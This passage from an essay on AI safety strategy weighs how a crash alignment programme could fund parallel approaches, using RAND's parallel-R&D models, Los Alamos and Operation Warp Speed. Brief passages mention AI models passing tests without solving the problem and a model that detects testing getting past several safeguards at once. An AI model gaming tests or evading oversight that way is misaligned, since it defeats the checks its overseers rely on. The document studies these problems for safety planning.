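Plan C is a pure crash programme, run by companies. Researchers would be studying a system very close to the one they wanted to align, so nearsightedness would hardly matter, and that system might do much of the research. A trial as short as Anthropic's five-day experiment would just fit into a two-month lead. But the plan ends in a release that may be irreversible. The companies would have to use methods for which they already had code and trained people, so they would largely have chosen their approach before the lead began. A government that expects Plan C should therefore spend money now on developing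 alternatives to the point where a company could adopt one in a few days.

Buterin objects that Plan C is in practice the same as an ordinary race, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side build dangerous AI as fast as they can. This affects timing as well as ethics, because if several companies each speed up to gain a lead that they intend to use for safety, the leads may disappear and the deadline will come sooner. Alexander replied, as quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one.

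*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a long pause in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. With ten more years, a safety programme could run tests lasting a year or more and give slow theoretical work time to finish. It would need to be large, but it would no longer need to be a crash programme. In the scenario, all AI research also becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so a researcher whose approach one company rejected could try the others. However, a pause can collapse, and officials who assumed they had until 2040 might find that they had six months and nothing ready to use.

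Geoffrey Irving, the head of Resolution, defends a kind of pause that falls between these two plans. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one company could stop training more capable models and move the staff to alignment and products, then resume if nobody else stopped. Alignment would suddenly gain many newcomers who did not know how long they would be staying. Most would probably join whichever approach was quickest to learn, unless the company had decided beforehand where else they were needed.

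Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), thinks many of the disputed measures would help both plans, though not equally. Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it persuaded each other on many points as they privately exchanged and revised the statements they later published in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026).

Simple arithmetic also suggests that combining alignment research with a delay is better than doing either alone. With two years left, the roughly 600 people in technical AI safety could do 1,200 person-years of work. A crash programme that doubled their number would raise this to 2,400, and so would a two-year delay without a programme. Doing both would give 4,800. Of the two ways to reach 2,400, the delay is better, because 600 people with four years can use what they learn in the first two to plan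 the last two, while 1,200 people with two years have to make more of their choices at the start.

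## How can a crash programme keep several approaches alive, and at what price?

A programme that has no time to find the best approach before it starts can fund several and choose between them later. The economist Richard Nelson set out the standard argument for this in 1961, after working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. RAND's economists thought the Air Force planned its research too centrally and fixed the details of new weapons too early. Nelson warned against dismissing rival projects as waste, since teams working on different designs don't duplicate each other's work.

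His example was a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011) goes through the figures again in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, but it finishes only one, choosing a good one if it can.

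With two prototypes, the chance that both are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88. With one prototype it is $90 million, so adding the second lowers the expected cost by $2 million.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs a further $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
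| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Scherer added the last row. Nelson had compared only prototypes built at the same time, but the Air Force could also test one design, stop if it was good, and otherwise try the next. This is the cheapest and slowest method. On these figures, it is the best choice only if a month's delay costs less than about $500,000, so the case for parallel approaches depends heavily on urgency.

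Nelson (1959) made an earlier version of the argument in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, giving three conditions that favour parallel work: the technical advance is large, nobody knows which option is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. Alignment easily meets the first two but only partly meets the third. Small experiments on today's models are cheap, but testing a method on the most capable models takes computing power that few organisations have.

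### Projects and assumptions

If each of n independent approaches has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Four approaches with a 20% chance each therefore give 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

This result depends on the four approaches being independent. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, such as that researchers can read a model's aims from its internal workings. The assumption has a 50% chance of being true, and if it is true, each approach has an independent 40% chance of success. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 44%.

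| Approaches | All independent | All resting on one assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% |
| 8 | 83% | 49% |
| 16 | 97% | 50% |

If every project relies on the same assumption, and that assumption is 50% likely to be true, the chance of success can't rise above 50%, however many projects there are. A director with four such projects could add four more and reach 49%. Moving two of the original four to a different assumption, also 50% likely to be true, would give 54% at no extra cost. A director who counts projects without checking which assumptions they share may think the programme is much more varied than it is.

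RAND's researchers concluded that running more than three or four parallel trials gained little, according to Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*. That is too few when each approach is unlikely to work. Scherer found that more approaches are worth funding when the reward is larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. In one of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success. The cheapest plan allows for 60 projects in six successive batches, which grow from six projects to 17, so that an early success saves the cost of the largest batches.

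### How Los Alamos changed bombs

Nelson also used the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists knew very little when it began. In October 1942 General Groves asked them how accurately they could estimate the amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb would need, and they said they could be off by a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

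Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, worked mainly on a gun that would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Its second priority was implosion, in which ordinary explosives crush a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, although the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, did not expect one during the war.

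Oppenheimer also doubted that implosion would be ready in time. He still put its main advocate, the physicist Seth Neddermeyer, in charge of a group to work on it (Brown and Borovina, 2021, *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*). The group began by using explosives to close iron pipes, and had trouble making anything collapse evenly. In the autumn of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann looked at its work and suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even and need less plutonium. Oppenheimer then recruited George Kistiakowsky, a leading explosives expert, and the laboratory built a new site for the work.

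The first plutonium from a reactor reached Los Alamos in April 1944. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which were made in a particle accelerator. The neutrons this released would start a chain reaction before the gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements confirmed this, and on 17 July the project abandoned the plutonium gun. According to the Department of Energy's history, implosion still seemed unlikely to work.

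Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. Its staff grew from about 1,100 to more than 2,500 in a year, according to Robert Seidel's Sciencemadness article *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*. That spring, Kistiakowsky had written a mock forecast in which the bomb failed its test at the end of the year and "Kistiakowsky goes nuts and is locked up". The implosion bomb worked in its first test on 16 July 1945.

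Neddermeyer's small implosion group cost very little for what it saved. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1,890 million in the money of the time. All of Los Alamos cost $74 million, less than 4% of that, and Neddermeyer's group accounted for only a small part of the Los Alamos figure. The Hanford plutonium works cost $390 million, and its plutonium would have been useless in the war without implosion. Most of the cost of pursuing several approaches came from producing two bomb materials in full-sized plants, not from studying two ways to set them off.

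Without Neddermeyer's group, somebody might still have thought of implosion in July 1944, since the idea was at least two years old. But Los Alamos would have had no explosives site, no Kistiakowsky and no results for von Neumann to improve on, and it had only a year left.

Lenfle thinks that economists who used this example missed part of it. They described a manager who runs several approaches in parallel, waits, and then picks the best one. In 1944 the project's leaders also moved people between approaches, brought back one they had rejected, and combined several competing approaches. The one they brought back was thermal diffusion, which uses temperature differences to enrich uranium. The physicist Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy, and in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it for a first, slight enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant, which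 cost $16 million, under 1% of the project's total cost. By the following spring the uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then magnetic separation.

The project could combine the methods because each took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium. Thermal diffusion was available because a different part of the government had kept funding it. Work on the centrifuge, which depended on the project for money, had ended five months earlier.

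### Six vaccines

In May 2020 the American government started Operation Warp Speed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. Moncef Slaoui, its chief adviser, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that officials decided on the first day to back four technologies, with two vaccines for each, to hedge against failure, delay and poor execution. They ended up backing six vaccines across three technologies, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

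Two of the vaccines used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. Two used a different, weakened virus to deliver similar instructions, and two contained the protein itself. Only the protein technology had already produced licensed vaccines. Yet the messenger RNA vaccines, one from Pfizer and BioNTech and the other from Moderna, came first. Regulators authorised both in December 2020, after trials found them about 95% effective. An official who had backed only the proven technology would have had no authorised vaccine that winter.

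All six vaccines in the portfolio, however, trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If the spike had been a bad target, all six would probably have failed.

The US government paid companies to expand production and make doses of Covid vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. General Perna, who was in charge of operations, told the Senate that the government had ordered 1.2 billion doses (Perna, 2021, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*). At two doses each, that was enough for 600 million people, twice as many as the government planned to vaccinate.

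Some of the excess was useful, because the vaccines suited different conditions. Pfizer's needed a freezer at −60°C or colder for long storage, while Janssen's candidate needed only one dose and would keep in a refrigerator for at least three months. Scherer's analysis supports paying for parallel work when a second success would be useful in its own right. A second success in alignment would be useful in this way if alignment is several problems, as Friederich and Dung suspect.

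Some things were in short supply however much the government paid. GAO found shortages of factories, materials and trained staff. At one plant, supplies that had arrived within a week before the pandemic now took four to 12 weeks. Officials also asked the military to lend 16 people for quality control. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the two authorised manufacturers owed by the end of March.

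A common test made it easy to choose among the vaccines. Each large trial had at least 30,000 volunteers, who received either the vaccine or a placebo. If 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and five in an equally large vaccine group, the vaccine is 95% effective. The companies agreed to measure success in the same way, so officials could compare their results. They could choose an unproven technology over a familiar one based on those results, without first settling which was better in theory.

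### More approaches, more false solutions

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes managers running approaches in parallel "until a clear choice can be made". To inform that choice, scientists at Los Alamos could measure how often plutonium atoms split, and those in Operation Warp Speed could count infections, but alignment researchers have no agreed test for comparing approaches.

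If the test for a solution is unreliable, a programme that funds more approaches will also produce more false solutions that pass it. Suppose each approach independently has a 20% chance of being a real solution, and every real solution passes the test. Officials adopt an approach that passes, choosing at random if several do.

| False solutions that pass the test | One approach: adopt a real solution | One approach: adopt a false one | Four approaches: adopt a real solution | Four approaches: adopt a false one |
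|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | 59% | 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 52% | 21% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 32% | 65% |

In every row, four approaches are more likely than one to produce a real solution. But if half of all false solutions pass, the programme will probably adopt something that doesn't work. That may be acceptable if people can notice the failure and try again, but the programme may do more harm than good if the false solution leads a company to release a system that nobody can correct.

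Judging by the table, additional money should also go towards better tests. A programme with four approaches and the worst test has a 32% chance of adopting a real solution. Improving the test so that only 10% of false solutions pass would raise this to 52% and cut the chance of adopting a false one by two thirds. A crash programme for alignment should therefore make test design one of its main research subjects, with its own rival teams.

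### Too few people

Nelson assumes in the calculation that adding a new approach doesn't weaken the others. That was roughly true of fighter prototypes, since the Air Force could pay another company to build one. But only about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety, and a new team would take many of its members from existing teams.

Suppose a programme's whole staff would have a 40% chance of success with one approach. If half the staff would have a 20% chance, splitting them between two independent approaches gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8²), which is slightly worse. If half the staff would still have a 28% chance, splitting them gives 48%. Splitting therefore helps when extra people add little to an approach, as in work that has to happen in a fixed order. It can lower the overall chance of success when a team needs a minimum size to do anything useful.

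A programme can make it easier to keep several approaches alive by training newcomers and hiring from nearby fields, as Britain's Alignment Project did, but neither helps much in the first year. AI systems that do research could help sooner.

### Separate funders and protected shares

Separate funders keep one office's mistakes from spreading to the whole field, and let its critics apply for money elsewhere. The Navy's work on thermal diffusion and the Pfizer vaccine are both good evidence for this approach. The American government bought doses of the vaccine but did not pay for its development. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wanted to spare the company's scientists the bureaucracy of government funding, according to Akarinohon's *Operation Warp Speed*. Pfizer's partner BioNTech did receive €375 million from the German government.

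A government could give separate budgets to several agencies, or to several people within one. In a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends appointing researchers for fixed terms to hand out small, fast grants. This scheme and support for doctoral students and other young researchers would together cost about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon points to an earlier programme of quick exploratory grants, in which more than 10% of projects had transformative results. That is encouraging, though it doesn't show how the same scientists would have done with ordinary grants.

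Having more funders adds administration, raises the chance that one of them backs something dangerous, and makes it harder to change direction quickly. Lenfle considers powerful central management essential to how the Manhattan Project handled its approaches, because somebody had to see all of them and move people between them. Although five independent agencies could have kept implosion alive, they could hardly have reorganised Los Alamos in two weeks. A government might therefore want one large programme that can move fast, and smaller funders outside it that the programme's director can't overrule.

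A protected share of the large programme's budget would help approaches that are behind. The leading approach couldn't receive this money, which would weaken the increasing returns in Arthur's model and protect other approaches from being dropped after a few unlucky results. Neddermeyer's group is the best historical evidence, although Oppenheimer protected it by his own judgement rather than by a rule.

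Reserving money for minority approaches means giving up whatever the favourite would have achieved with it. It would also cause a good deal of argument about what counts as a minority approach, since researchers would have an incentive to describe ordinary work as unconventional. A rule that no approach may receive more than, say, 40% of the budget might be easier to enforce, but people could still evade it by giving one approach two names. To limit this, the programme could ask applicants which assumption would make their project fail if it were false, and apply the cap to all projects that share an assumption.

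A protected team also needs enough people and equipment to show whether its idea works. Neddermeyer's experiments with pipes were enough to keep implosion under discussion, but turning it into a bomb took von Neumann, Kistiakowsky and eventually most of the laboratory. Oppenheimer replaced Neddermeyer with Kistiakowsky as head of the implosion work and moved Neddermeyer to an advisory post.

### Expiry dates

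Expiry dates make it harder to renew a project simply because people and equipment already depend on it. In the cancer virus programme, reviewers found that near-automatic renewal had made contractors complacent. In 1958 the RAND economists Burton Klein and William Meckling recommended committing money in stages. As Lenfle describes it, they compared two imaginary managers. Mr Optimizer looks for the best design at the outset, while Mr Skeptic keeps his options open and reviews what he has learned before each new commitment. They thought Mr Skeptic would do better.

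If the stages are too short, however, the programme will drop some good approaches too early. It can soften this by letting the funding for an approach expire before its researchers' contracts do, so that they can try something else without losing their jobs.

When Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun, he kept the option of restarting it. Because the measurements that ruled the gun out were new and might be wrong, he told Groves that the project should lose no essential people or equipment for the next month. If the measurements had been wrong, the laboratory could have restarted the work with no more than a month's delay. A cancelled alignment project could likewise keep its code, data and a few of its staff until another team had repeated the result that ended it. That would cost little compared with rebuilding the team.

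### Adversarial review

In an adversarial review, the programme pays people to try to prove a result wrong. This guards against colleagues agreeing too soon, as they do in Zollman's model. It also guards against misleading milestones, like those for sparse autoencoders before DeepMind's team compared them with a simpler method.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends an internal audit team modelled on one at Anthropic, whose job is to demonstrate how the company's alignment methods could fail. A second team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people who want the project to continue don't calculate its dangers. Both teams would need some of the field's best researchers, who would then have less time to develop methods of their own.

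A hostile review at the wrong moment could also cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Implosion would have failed such a review in the spring of 1944, when even Kistiakowsky doubted that it would work. Reviewers should be hard on a team that says its method is ready to use, because a false solution could be disastrous, but much easier on a team that only wants another year to explore an idea.

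### Prizes

A funder offering a prize chooses the goal and leaves the approach to the competitors. An outsider can win without first persuading a panel, as in DARPA's speech recognition contests, which removes some of the advantage of a head start. Warp Speed's orders for Pfizer's vaccine had some of the same effect, because the company could choose its own methods and sell the result.

Prizes disadvantage people without money, because entrants have to do the work before they are paid. Prizes also need a precise test, and a bad test attracts entries that pass it without solving the problem, as Anthropic found with its copies of Claude.

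In an advance market commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets certain requirements. Kraprayoon favours these commitments only for problems with well-defined milestones, such as building secure computing clusters for training AI, and recommends fast grants for more basic research. By that reasoning, an alignment programme could offer prizes for finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a model, but not for "solving alignment".

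### Variety inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper covers a scenario in which a variety of approaches would be hardest to preserve, where the US government has taken control of developing artificial general intelligence and put all the work into one project. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts on safety and governance about how to make such a project less dangerous, and takes no position on whether the government should start one.

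The paper recommends a separate team for each line of safety research, since nobody knows which will work or how hard alignment is. The teams would meet regularly, and could merge if one direction looked particularly promising. Separate teams would stop the most popular approach from taking all the researchers at the start. The merger rule is riskier, because a direction can look promising after a lucky start, and all the teams would hear about it at the same meetings.

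The wartime enrichment plants suggest that a better reason to merge is that the results can be combined. A developer might train a model with human feedback, inspect its internal workings and restrict what it can do. Combining these safeguards helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that could tell when people were testing it might get past several of them at once.

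Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal process, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for staff who think the project is making a mistake. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would review a technical objection, and a representative could present it to keep the objector anonymous. Anonymity addresses the fear that kept many critics of the cancer virus programme from giving their names. The process would take little staff time, but the evidence for it is mixed. Fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using similar channels at American agencies, and some who used them did face retaliation.

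The strongest safeguard in the paper is a board with the legal power to stop the project. Before training a large model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the technical teams would have to make a safety case that a supermajority of the board accepted. That would counter the momentum of a project that has already spent billions. It would also cause delays, possibly long ones, because according to Hastings-Woodhouse, nobody can yet make a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's.

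The board would need members who understand the dangers, and few people do. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and suggests recruiting from organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. People from those organisations would know the subject, but they would also bring the field's current assumptions. This would matter less if the board only decided whether a system was safe enough to proceed. Under the paper's proposal, the board would also help choose which safety research to pursue. To protect minority approaches, a programme would do better to leave that choice to people with separate budgets.
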